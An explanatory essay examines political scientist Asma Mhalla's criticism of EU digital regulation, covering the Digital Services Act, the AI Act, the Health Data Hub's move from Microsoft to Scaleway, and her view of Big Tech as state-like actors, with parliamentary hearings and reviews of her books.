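# Asma Mhalla on European digital sovereignty, the Digital Services Act and AI regulation

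## Who Asma Mhalla is and which European laws she is judging

Asma Mhalla is a French-Tunisian political scientist who writes about the power of the largest technology companies and their ties to governments. Since 2021 she has criticised how the European Union handles those companies. The EU has responded to their rise mostly with legislation, and Mhalla doubts that legislation can discipline them unless Europe also has industrial and political power.

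Mhalla is based at the Laboratoire d'anthropologie politique, a research group run jointly by the EHESS, a French graduate school of social sciences, and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Seven Stories Press, her publisher, also lists a research fellowship at New York University in its biography, *Asma Mhalla*. She teaches at Sciences Po and the École polytechnique, and Polytechnique Insights also lists Columbia. According to the press sheet for Seuil's *Technopolitique* (2024), she has advised public institutions on technology policy and presented "CyberPouvoirs", a radio series on France Inter, in the summer of 2023. Her doctorate is in political studies rather than law, which may help explain why her complaint about EU regulation is mainly about power.

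Mhalla has published two books, both bestsellers in France. In *Technopolitique* (2024), she argues that the technology giants have become hybrid entities that take part in wars and redraw the limits of sovereignty, and that their tools turn ordinary citizens into soldiers. In *Cyberpunk, le nouveau système totalitaire* (2025), she sees a new totalitarianism in the United States of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, one that works more through platforms, AI systems and cloud services than through censorship. Penguin Random House's catalogue entry for the English edition, *Cyberpunk*, gives French sales of more than 50,000 copies.

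Mhalla uses "Big Tech" to mean the largest technology companies, which she treats as political and military actors as well as businesses. "Big State" is her name for a state that works closely with these companies and uses their tools to pursue power.

### Sovereignty and autonomy

Politicians use "digital sovereignty" loosely. In its simplest sense, it means a political community's ability to set and enforce its own rules over the technology it depends on. The related EU aim of "strategic autonomy" means being able to act without depending on outside powers for critical goods and services.

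Europe can set the rules for a technology and still depend on a foreign company to supply it. French public authorities placed the Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical data, with Microsoft. European and French law applied to the data, but the state had to rely on an American supplier.

Mhalla commented on that case in *L'État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps mais fait du management de programme*, a Souveraine Tech interview from when the EU was still negotiating its platform laws. The interviewer had called sovereignty the supreme power. Mhalla declined the phrase because it sounded totalising to her, and defined sovereignty as a people's capacity to determine its own course within a given set of rules and a political architecture, such as representative democracy and the rule of law. She said elected politicians exercise that power only by temporary delegation and tend to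 forget this.

Mhalla's starting point differs slightly from the one common among lawyers. A French legal text in DICE's *Dossier bibliographique* (2024) presents European digital sovereignty as a way to restore states' capacity to act, with the EU as the means. Mhalla starts with the people, so a government could regain much control over its technology and still fail her test if citizens had no say in how it used that control. She also thinks a supplier's nationality matters less than it seems to, because states short of money and technical skill hand their projects to private firms and come to depend on them, whether French or foreign.

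Her definition sets a demanding standard for a law. The EU must have the authority to pass it, and the law must also make the companies change their behavior in ways that Europeans chose.

### The Digital Services Act

The law Mhalla discusses most is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It covers companies that carry or host other people's online content and offer services in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Lawyers call this reach extraterritoriality. The DSA creates almost no new categories of forbidden speech. National and EU law already determine what is illegal, and the European Parliament sums up the principle as "what is illegal offline should also be illegal online".

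Duties under the Digital Services Act grow with a service's role and size. All intermediaries have some duties, hosting services have more, and online platforms have more still. The heaviest fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services one by one, usually from user numbers that the companies themselves report. If a company withholds its numbers, the Commission may use other information. The extra duties apply four months after the company is notified. In one of the newest cases, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

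On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's list contained 28 designated services. The companies behind them are American, Chinese and European, as EU Law Analysis (2026) notes, but roughly twenty of the services belong to American organisations, including five from Google. The European services are Zalando, a German fashion retailer, and two Czech pornography sites, unless one also counts Booking.com, which operates from the Netherlands under an American parent.

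What must a very large platform do? At least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to change the picture badly, it has to assess the "systemic risks" of its service. The European Parliament and Council put these into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy and the rights of children;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
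- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must examine how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising systems and data handling affect each risk. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The law lists many possible measures, from redesigning an interface to changing an algorithm, but the company initially decides which to use.

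An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks compliance every year and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor also makes recommendations. The company then has a month to say how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation if it justifies the refusal and describes any alternative it has adopted.

Most of the knowledge about a platform starts out inside the platform, but the DSA gives outsiders several ways to obtain it. The Commission can demand data, interview staff, inspect premises and order a company to explain its algorithms. Researchers can also apply for access to data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding of the work, show that the data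 are necessary and can be kept secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not hold the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It cannot simply refuse, because a public official makes the decision.

That official is the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment. For 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list, that country is Ireland. The regulator of one mid-sized member state therefore decides most requests from researchers across the Union for access to the largest platforms' data.

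Enforcement is divided in a similar way. The country where an ordinary platform is established supervises it. The Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms, and it can also take over enforcement of their other obligations. In a case against a very large platform, the Commission typically opens proceedings, gathers evidence and sends the company preliminary findings. The company replies and may offer commitments, and the Commission can close the case by making them binding. Otherwise, the Commission adopts a decision of non-compliance, with or without a fine. If the breach concerns systemic risks, the company must also draw up a plan to fix it, including a further audit.

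The European Parliament and Council capped fines at 6% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, and at 1% for misleading investigators or obstructing an inspection. To force compliance with a decision, the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for every day of delay. For a company that takes in €100 billion a year, the 6% and 5% ceilings come to €6 billion and about €14 million a day. The Commission began using its power to fine in December 2025.

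The law's usual sanction is a financial penalty. Cutting off a service is far harder. A national regulator can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks at a time, but only after its other powers have failed, and only when the infringement causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

### The AI Act

Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules for artificial intelligence when most governments had responded to it with ethics guidelines and other non-binding texts. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) came into force on 1 August 2024. Like the DSA, it applies to suppliers outside Europe who sell into the EU.

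The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and bans the riskiest practices, such as "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to also ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new ban covers tools built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier has no adequate safeguards. The amending law also gave companies more time to meet some other obligations.

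High-risk systems are the next tier below the bans. Some are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery or medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. Their suppliers must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. A lighter class of systems is subject only to transparency rules. People should know that they are talking to a machine, and suppliers must mark AI-generated content. All other systems, which make up most software, face almost none of these requirements.

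Sorting by use works badly for a model with thousands of uses, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, like those that underlie ChatGPT and that other companies build into their own products. It requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material.

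Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they could pose across the Union, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations engineers count to measure computing effort.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces those on general-purpose models. Since the July 2026 amendment, the office also supervises, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine or is one itself. The Commission therefore supervises OpenAI both as a model provider and as the operator of ChatGPT, which is now a designated search engine.

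The European Parliament and Council wrote that officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. They also urged the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though this request is in the preamble and doesn't specify how many.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Developers of general-purpose models face the second ceiling, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines. For large companies the higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €100 billion in sales would risk €7 billion for a forbidden system and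 €3 billion, half the DSA maximum, for breaking the rules on its models.

### Rules for other people's technology

Mhalla also judges two other laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, limits how dominant platforms may treat competitors and users, for instance by forbidding them to rank their own services above rivals'. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs what organisations may do with personal data.

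On paper, these laws are strong. They apply across borders, open companies' systems to inspection, and set fines that rise with global sales. But most of the services they govern are American, and the companies that run them are also subject to American law. Souveraine Tech records Mhalla's early judgment that the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA were symbolic victories that did not change the balance of power. Whether she is right depends on whether Europe can enforce its rules while owning little of the technology.

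## 2021 to 2022: symbolic legal victories and a plan for industrial power

In July 2021, while members of the European Parliament were still filing amendments to the draft DSA, Mhalla took part in a workshop on how Europe would enforce it. Mouvement Européen, a pro-European association, organised the workshop with What's Up EU and the alumni association of Sciences Po. The resulting note lists Aymeric Belaud, Cyrille Dalmont, Ronan Hardouin and Mhalla as participants. It doesn't attribute opinions to named participants, and it credits some opinions only to certain speakers, so the views in it are the panel's and not necessarily Mhalla's.

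### Judges, money and expertise

The panel first discussed the courts. Judges are responsible for deciding whether a post is illegal, but by the panel's count France had only 11 judges per 100,000 inhabitants. The panel accepted that courts could not hear every case, but it wanted at least some criminal trials to set limits publicly, and cited the recent trial over the online harassment of a teenager known as Mila.

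The draft law offered a way to settle disputes out of court, but the panel could not tell who would run it. If public money was short, the platforms might run it themselves, and Facebook's own "supreme court" for content decisions could gain official status. The panel also considered private arbitrators independent of both platforms and regulators, and administrative bodies like Hadopi, the French agency against online piracy.

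The panel also thought that neither national nor European regulators had the money or technical skill to monitor the volume of online content, so they would have to delegate much of the work. For some time, most of the expertise would remain with the companies they were supposed to supervise. Even a well-staffed regulator would need the platforms to carry out its decisions. The panel expected the DSA to achieve far less than its drafters hoped if the platforms did not cooperate.

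The final law met some of these concerns. It gives the Commission powers of investigation and charges the largest platforms an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. But officials need considerable expertise to tell whether a company's explanation of its algorithm is complete.

The panel was also uneasy about the division of power between Brussels and the member states. Sweden and Hungary differ sharply on the public visibility of homosexuality, and France defends a right to blaspheme that many other Europeans do not accept. If the law let the country where users live act, rather than the country where the company is based, a government could use it for political ends. The panel would have preferred a directive, which each state writes into its own law, to a regulation, which applies directly everywhere. Some speakers doubted that member states had given the Commission enough authority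 to rule on civil liberties.

The panel wanted regulators strong enough to deal with the platforms, but some of its members did not want the Commission to gain that much power. In her interview with Souveraine Tech, Mhalla focused less on who should regulate the platforms than on the fact that Europe does not own them.

### Symbolic victories

According to Souveraine Tech's *Notre interview par Liberté Numérique*, Bertrand Leblanc-Barbedienne runs the newsletter and publishes a long interview every week. The interview with Mhalla is undated but most likely comes from late 2021 or early 2022. She describes the DSA and DMA as still in progress, and negotiators agreed on both in spring 2022. She mentions metaverses as something new, which fits the months after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. She also cites Russia's treatment of Twitter as an example of what a sovereign state can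 do, which would have been an odd choice after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Mhalla told Souveraine Tech that the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA were only symbolic victories. They did not go far enough, she said, and Europe remained "un marché de consommateurs" (a market of consumers). She argued that American companies were capturing Europeans' data and habits while answering to American law, which reaches beyond American territory. Meanwhile, in her view, the EU was spending its time trying to agree on marginal repairs to a system that was never built to defend its interests. Asked whether a French technology giant would have behaved any better than the American ones, she said perhaps not, but Europe could then have regulated its own technology under its own law.

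Only the GDPR was in force when she said this, so her judgment of the other two laws was a forecast.

Mhalla's argument is weakest where she presents Europe's role as a market of consumers as a sign of weakness, because that market is also the source of the EU's power over foreign companies. Google and Meta accept European rules, and fines based on worldwide turnover work, because the companies want to keep selling to Europeans. A country can regulate cars well without making any. Her argument is much stronger for services that Europeans cannot easily do without. A regulator can threaten a company with the loss of its European business, but the threat is less credible if hospitals, ministries and employers would stop working without the company's services.

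Others in France have made similar arguments. Coelho (2021), in a report for the Institut Rousseau, a French think tank, argued that the EU's industrial policy was too small and that regulators without access to a company's code have no control over it. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale inquiry hearing in the 2025–2026 session attributed the country's digital vulnerability mainly to a lack of home-grown supply rather than a lack of regulation.

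### Mixed sovereignty

Mhalla begins her own plan by calling for an end to overly radical "incantations". She doesn't think Europe can replace American technology soon, so she proposes a "mixed" sovereignty in which Europe would work with Big Tech where useful but keep strategic assets and the core functions of the state under public control. The plan has short-term and long-term parts, but work on both would start at once.

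In the short term, Mhalla's plan would have Europe cooperate with the large companies on projects of general interest and use these to acquire technology and skills on a massive scale. She takes China as her model. Over 20 to 30 years, Europe would move from buying finished services to making the more valuable parts itself.

For the long term, Mhalla proposes an industrial policy. She wants to change French and European competition law, which she says prevents the creation of large groups, and to use public procurement to support the industry. She also wants governments to stop spreading money thinly across many small companies. In her view, France should instead redirect the €1.2 billion already allocated to French Tech, the state's start-up programme, towards advanced technology and a few strategic niches, such as mobility, space, biotechnology and advanced robotics. Joint public and private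 research programmes would support them.

The last part of Mhalla's plan is diplomatic. She argues that Europe should demand reciprocity and protect its strategic assets, and that a government should be ready to end a partnership or stop a service altogether. She admits that this would have consequences and calls accepting them political courage.

Mhalla doesn't explain why the companies would hand over their technology, and the comparison with China makes this gap more obvious. In many industries, China let foreign companies set up only with a Chinese partner, so it could make technology transfer a condition of entry. It also kept out several of the large American platforms, which left room for Chinese ones to grow. Europe let the same platforms in long ago, and its own laws and trade agreements commit it to staying fairly open. So Europe would be asking companies to train future competitors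 in return for access they already have.

Public procurement is the best tool in her plan. A ministry that buys cloud services can use the contract to require the supplier to train local engineers, use open formats or grant a licence to the software. That could work for services the state pays for, but it would do little about search engines or social networks, which earn their money from advertisers.

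A plan that lasts 20 or 30 years also needs a state that can stick to it. Mhalla says in the same interview that France has not had a strategist state for a long time, only one that manages programmes. Her plan therefore depends on a kind of government she says France lacks. She recognises this and says the task is to rebuild the state itself, but she doesn't say how, or whether the industrial policy would have to wait until that is done.

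Mhalla went too far when she said that strictly nothing in law prevented France from cutting off a platform, as Russia had done with Twitter. The workshop panel had already pointed out that France's Constitutional Council treats the ability to speak on social networks as a constitutional freedom. When the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in May 2024, the country's highest administrative court later ruled the block unlawful. A government can decline to renew its own contract with a supplier much more easily than it can take a service away from the public.

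Some advocates of European sovereignty did not accept the idea of catching up. In Souveraine Tech's interview *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés* (2022), Bernard Benhamou, who heads the Institut de la Souveraineté Numérique, wanted Europeans to design the next generation of key technologies and stop lamenting their supposed lag behind the United States and China. His approach avoids the transfer problem, since Europe would not need to learn from its rivals. But Europe could still depend on others, because new technologies often run on cloud services and chips that they already sell.

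### The Health Data Hub

The contract that put French health data on Microsoft's servers is the best test of these ideas, because the state was the customer and could choose. A law of July 2019 created the Health Data Hub, now officially the Plateforme des données de santé, to give researchers access to health data without patients' names. It supported 233 research projects in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* reports that the ministry expected no European cloud service to be ready before 2025 and chose Microsoft's Azure without a call for tenders.

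Mhalla called the choice obviously problematic, for industrial and political reasons. She said the state had behaved like a project manager, looking for a quick turnkey product that demanded the least effort. She conceded that the American services were better and performed well from the start, but argued that a state that always avoids the harder option will never build an industry. She asked what France was prepared to give up in the short term. She also said the country was in "damage control" over the data already with Microsoft and should find another solution quickly.

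Moving the platform to another host took years. The hard part was finding one with the security features and computing tools that the platform used, though a November 2019 study that Health Data Hub (2024) published describes a system designed to be as easy to move as possible, with no proprietary data formats. Exporting 100 terabytes would cost about €7,000.

In autumn 2020, InterHop (2020) and 17 other plaintiffs asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the arrangement. They objected to the lack of a tender and to the reach of American law over the data of more than 67 million people. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the judge accepted that American intelligence services might request the data but did not think this justified a suspension.

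In a letter of 19 November 2020, the health minister agreed with the head of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, that the platform should have a new technical solution in less than two years. In February 2023 a successor wrote that no alternative existed yet and proposed that the CNIL approve uses of the data one at a time in the meantime. Two French cloud companies went to court over what they saw as a broken promise. The Conseil d'État (2025) dismissed the case because it held that the minister had only proposed a temporary arrangement and had never given up the goal. It therefore found no decision to annul, although the deadline had passed more than two years earlier.

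Parliament tried next with a law of 21 May 2024, which restricted the use of private cloud services for sensitive state data and gave the government six months to issue the decree implementing the restriction. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026), a case study of the decision to leave Microsoft, reports that the decree was more than a year late by early February 2026.

In February 2025 the CNIL authorised the European Medicines Agency to use French health data on the platform for three years for the Darwin EU project. Several associations challenged the decision. On 20 March 2026, in *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres*, the Conseil d'État found the hosting lawful under the GDPR, although it could not completely exclude American requests for the data through Microsoft's parent company. Microsoft would keep the data in France, officials would replace patients' identities with codes, and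 auditors would check the host regularly. The plaintiffs could not rely on the 2024 law because its decree did not yet exist when the CNIL made its decision.

This ruling supports Mhalla's argument more than anything in the interview. The GDPR worked as written and a court applied it carefully, but France still faced a risk from American law that it could reduce but not remove. The stricter French law might have dealt with that risk, but the government had not made it usable.

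By then the government was already preparing to leave Microsoft. The platform had opened a tender for a partial solution in July 2025, while it studied whether it could move everything at once. In early 2026 an expert mission found that a direct move was technically feasible, and in February the government announced that it would move the hosting away from Microsoft by the end of the year (Euronews, 2026). On 23 April 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) chose Scaleway, a French cloud company, after a two-and-a-half-month selection process with more than 350 technical requirements. No candidate met all of them, and some security features still had to be built.

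The first stage is for the platform to host its own copy of the main national database of health insurance claims. In May the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) told its general assembly to expect this at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027. In a roadmap from the same month, *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (2026), it still listed the migration as under development and promised to keep the existing service running during the work. Choosing a new host therefore did not immediately end the dependence on Microsoft.

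The ministry could say it was right, since it had expected no European option before 2025 and the platform found one in 2026. Mhalla would reply that suppliers improve when large customers give them work, and that France spent those years giving the work to Microsoft. The platform's announcement offers some support for her view, since the platform expects its unusual requirements to improve what the French cloud industry can offer. There is less support for her proposal for technology transfer, because the platform attributes its move to the rapid progress of French and European cloud services and does not mention skills obtained from Microsoft.

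The move to Scaleway reduces exposure to American law, but Scaleway is also a private company, and the state still depends on a supplier, which Mhalla considers a problem whatever the supplier's nationality. The Health Data Hub is also only one of many stores of French medical data. Public authorities have put €75 million into hospital data warehouses, and in November 2026 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found progress there but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete, as Boero (2026) reported in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*.

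## 2022 to 2024: why companies that act like states are hard to regulate

In the Health Data Hub affair, Microsoft was a supplier that France found hard to replace. Between 2022 and 2024, Mhalla argued that the largest technology companies had become governments' rivals for influence and instruments of American power, as well as suppliers. She concluded that laws written for ordinary businesses would miss much of what these companies did.

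This is the argument of *Technopolitique*. Its publisher, Seuil, describes the alliance of Big Tech and the Big State as a two-headed Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. The companies and the state do not always have the same interests. The companies help the United States compete with China, but they also disrupt American democracy.

Mhalla explained the idea further in an interview with Politique Internationale, a French foreign affairs journal. The interview is undated but most likely comes from 2024, because she speaks of 2023 as past and of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as current, and discusses Elon Musk without mentioning his part in Donald Trump's campaign or government. She says the companies became "hybrid" by acting in politics, diplomacy and war and by becoming key suppliers to the state, rather than by selling in many markets.

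Some of her examples are weak. She cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who toured the world in 2023 to promote ChatGPT, but chief executives have always lobbied governments. She also calls the American and Chinese versions of the Big State very similar, although the Communist Party can force a Chinese technology company to obey within weeks, while American companies regularly take their government to court.

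Her better examples concern Musk and Ukraine. A fine works best when the company cares mainly about money, the government imposing the fine can do without the company's services, and the company's home government stays out of the dispute. Mhalla did not set out her argument this way, but her cases give reasons to doubt that any of these conditions holds.

### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion. On 7 December Mhalla appeared before the culture and education committee of the French National Assembly with Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the government on digital policy. One deputy said more than 5,700 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had already left. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 15* (2022), Mhalla said free speech was a pretext and Musk was using Twitter to prepare a post-Trump American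 right.

Mhalla was correct that the purchase had a political side, but the right kept backing Trump. Musk, who favoured Florida governor Ron DeSantis at the time of the purchase, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent heavily on his campaign.

Babinet thought the main problem was that fines were too small. He said that technology companies' shares go up on the day they are fined, and he wanted penalties worth several months of turnover. The DSA's ceiling of 6% of annual turnover is worth about 22 days. Larger fines would probably work on a company that wants profit. They would have less effect on an owner who accepts losses in return for political influence, although even a very rich owner has to consider lenders and advertisers.

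Musk's Twitter also showed how much regulators had counted on goodwill. Belaud, Dalmont and colleagues (2021) discussed a "good Samaritan" clause in *Atelier 4*, the note from the July 2021 workshop, to encourage platforms to do more than the law requires. They thought it would be a step backwards if platforms did only what regulators ordered. The DSA contains such a clause, which protects companies that look for illegal content on their own initiative, but it is of little use if a platform's owner doesn't want to look.

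The Digital Services Act's duties for very large platforms did not bind Twitter until August 2023, so Elon Musk's purchase of the company did not test the law. Since that date, the duties have applied regardless of the owner's views on moderation.

### Private technology in the war in Ukraine

On 15 May 2024 Mhalla told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that the United States was helping Ukraine with technology from private companies (*Compte rendu n° 55*, 2024). She named Starlink (Musk's satellite internet service), Palantir (data analysis software for armies and police forces), Clearview AI (facial recognition), Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Babinet had told deputies in 2022 that Starlink kept the front lines online.

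A government that depends on a company in wartime has a reason to avoid disputes with it over other matters. Musk controls both Starlink and Twitter, so a European government might hesitate to punish Twitter while an ally's army relies on Starlink. The DSA doesn't protect against this pressure, because it regulates online services and not their owners' other businesses. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mhalla calls these technologies "dual" because civilians and armies use the same tools, and European law mainly regulates the civilian uses.

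Her example from Gaza is less useful. She mentioned Lavender and Habsora, programs that helped Israel choose targets, but these were the Israeli army's own systems. They are evidence that armies use AI, but not much help in judging whether armies depend on Big Tech.

### Would the companies defy Washington?

The other witness in May 2024 was Charles Thibout, a researcher associated with the French think tank IRIS, who was writing a thesis on Google and the state. He and Mhalla disagreed about how far the companies could separate themselves from the American government.

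Mhalla thought the French debate on the reach of American law had become hysterical. She granted that the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, two American laws on access to data, were a problem for sensitive information. But Google had recently announced a fully disconnected cloud, and she said that in an extreme crisis between France and the United States it would be possible to cut the links and keep the infrastructure running under local control. This is a clear change from her interview with Souveraine Tech, where the reach of American law was one of her main complaints.

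Thibout could not imagine the companies refusing to obey Washington in the long run. He recalled that in 2018 Google withdrew from a contract to analyse drone images for the American military, partly because its employees objected. In the same month, it signed an AI partnership with Tsinghua University in Beijing. He said American defence leaders came close to accusing Google of treason, and American companies then began to pull out of China, under pressure from China as well.

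Thibout's story fits Mhalla's theory better than her own example does. If Big Tech and the Big State are two heads of one creature, Europe can hardly count on one to protect it from the other. A disconnected cloud would make French data harder for American agencies to reach, but its customers would still need Google's software and updates.

Thibout also doubted that European governments wanted independence. He thought they hoped to attract American investment, spread the technology through their economies and avoid falling out with the companies or with Washington. The committee's chairman, Jean-Louis Bourlanges, joked that the Americans bring the technology and the French bring Versailles, the palace where French presidents entertain foreign investors. If Thibout was right, governments may go easy on the companies to attract their investment, even where they could manage without it.

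### A milder verdict on the Digital Services Act

In her interview with Souveraine Tech, Mhalla had called the EU's digital laws symbolic victories. At the December 2022 Assemblée nationale hearing, she called the DSA necessary but insufficient. When a deputy suggested that she thought such measures did not work, she corrected the deputy and said the same of laws in general.

She explained why by dividing cyberspace into three layers. The bottom layer is the physical infrastructure. The middle layer is information systems and protocols, where most cyberattacks happen, and the top layer is the services that people see and use, such as social networks. She said that Europe was fragile at all three levels, and that without its own technology, regulation could give it only a defensive sovereignty based on norms. The DSA works mainly on the top layer, so it can make a social network change its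 recommendations but can't give Europe a cloud industry or a supply of chips.

Mhalla also worried about enforcement. So much content circulates that platforms have to moderate it with algorithms, which in her view amounts to automating the work of the state and the courts. France already had plenty of law, going back to the press law of 1881, but lacked the staff and technical means to apply it. Several French bodies shared the work: Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator; Viginum, which watches for foreign interference online; and a planned unit at the foreign ministry. She feared that each would work in isolation, and she wanted them to tell the public more about the interference they found.

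Mhalla raised the issue of silos again in Politique Internationale. She said Europe had started very late and had relied mainly on declarations of principle, but Brussels had now drawn up rules that limited the power of the major platforms. She thought it essential to lay down some markers, even though digital legislation was probably only beginning, but she found that a global approach was missing.

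The complaint about a late start is only partly fair. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and the United States still has no general federal law of that kind. But the EU was much later to regulate how platforms recommend and moderate content. The complaint about silos is fairer, because officials still need a company's consent to use what they learn under the DSA when enforcing the AI Act.

Mhalla no longer called the laws symbolic. She now said they set real limits, although she still thought that rules alone would leave Europe dependent. Over the same years she became more worried about the companies. In 2022 she told deputies that social networks had become antidemocratic by nature, because their business model promotes some content at the expense of the rest, so ideas never compete on equal terms. Babinet was more hopeful. He called the DSA and DMA a major advance because they impose duties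 before harm occurs, and he wanted users to help moderate platforms, as they do on Wikipedia.

If Mhalla is right about the business model, the DSA is seriously limited, because a company can comply with it and still depend on users' attention for its revenue.

### The AI Act

Mhalla said much less about the AI Act than about the platforms. Her main comments on the Act come from the May 2024 Assemblée nationale hearing, two months after the European Parliament voted for the law and six days before member states gave it final approval.

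She welcomed the Act as a statement of European values and fundamental rights, and thought Europe had been right to move early in the hope of a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules. But she found the strategy unfinished and the text rather rigid, and she expected its structure to become heavy and bureaucratic. In her view, Europe had not resolved the conflict between regulation and innovation. China adjusted its rules step by step, though with social control as a central aim, and the United States had mostly given guidelines to federal agencies.

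Mhalla also said the Act hardly dealt with the danger to democracy, apart from requiring companies to mark AI-generated content. She called this a techno-legal fix that people could hack or get around. She was right that such marks can fail, but the Act does more than she said. It bans some forms of manipulation, as the deputy Véronique Besse pointed out at the same hearing, and it treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk.

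Her two complaints are also in tension. A law that did more to protect elections would probably be longer and more burdensome, and she did not say which existing duties she would drop to compensate.

A government that wants surveillance tools for its own police is poorly placed to write strict rules for the companies that sell them. The Act lets police use real-time facial recognition in public under certain conditions, and Thibout thought these exceptions broad enough to invite abuse. This problem fits Mhalla's idea of the Big State more closely, and she had a similar fear. She told Politique Internationale that cheap mass surveillance would tempt democracies, and she urged deputies to examine the automated video surveillance planned for the Paris Olympics.

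### Democratic control and public education

In its summary of *Technopolitique*, Seuil calls for "political innovation" in response to the companies' power. In the hearings, Mhalla described what this might involve. She said a country should decide what kind of society it wants before asking which technologies would help. She spoke of a new social contract built with these technologies rather than against them. She also still wanted the targeted industrial policy and selective cooperation with Big Tech that she had proposed earlier.

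She did not say who would make these choices or how citizens could overrule them. For long-term technology strategy, she suggested the Haut-commissariat au plan, the government's planning office, but that is a body of officials and experts. When a deputy asked about the surveillance of citizens, she said she had no settled view and that everything would depend on how much the French cared. She said their silence so far was deafening. By her account, then, France lacked the public demand that democratic control would need.

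This may be why she emphasized education so much. She told deputies in 2022 that moderation would never be enough, because nobody could check all content without resorting to censorship. Citizens would have to learn to cope with some of it themselves. She admired the Canadian and Finnish approaches and wanted more money for Clemi, the French centre for media education, so that every school could use its courses. She also wanted to reach adults, since the people who spread conspiracy theories are generally not teenagers. She thought the lessons should draw on history, philosophy and geopolitics and go well beyond tips for checking a source.

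By 2024 her language had become more military. She told the foreign affairs committee that everyone should know they are a target and be "cognitively armed". She gave gentler advice to readers of Politique Internationale, suggesting that they take a few seconds to "cool off" before reacting to content and ask where it came from and what it is for. She was sceptical of official limits on screen time, which she thought hard to enforce.

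This is sensible advice, but it addresses only a small part of the problem she describes. A careful reader can ignore a false post but can do nothing about an army's dependence on Starlink, or about an algorithm that decides which posts millions of other people see. Mhalla offered no evidence that media education works on that scale. She also said that very crude fakes had circulated during Argentina's elections without causing real trouble, which suggests that voters can sometimes cope without special training.

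### "Us" and "them"

*Technopolitique* received some harsh reviews. In April 2024 the sociologist Dominique Boullier, writing in the online journal AOC, criticised Mhalla for investigating too little and for a hyperbolic style. He complained that she piled up words such as "hyper", "big" and "meta" without defining them precisely, and found the book inconsistent on economics, technology and international affairs. In May Régnauld told readers of his technology blog, *Mais où va le Web*, that he had written a critique, which appeared in the online magazine LVSL. He objected that Mhalla was reluctant to name the people, companies and governments responsible, which left a very general story about "us" and "them".

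The interview with Politique Internationale has the same faults. Asked about the ties between Big Tech and the Big State, Mhalla says listing all the projects would take too long and gives one brief example, Microsoft in the United Kingdom. She then describes the risk to "us", meaning democratic society.

Mhalla was more precise at the May 2024 Assemblée nationale hearing, four weeks after Boullier's review. She told deputies that the term "digital giants" covered very different companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and to some extent Meta had become established industries and partners in discussion, while newer companies were less mature. She recommended looking at the details and avoiding generic analysis. She didn't present this as a reply to Boullier, but she conceded much of his point.

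Much of her case about Europe holds despite these criticisms. Anyone can check whether a ministry depends on Microsoft, whether American law applies to its data or whether a regulator has enough staff, without an exact definition of Big Tech. The new claim in *Technopolitique*, that governments are too dependent on these companies to discipline them, is easier to challenge. If it is true, there should be cases in which a European authority held back because it needed the company it was regulating, but Mhalla did not name one in the hearings or the interview.

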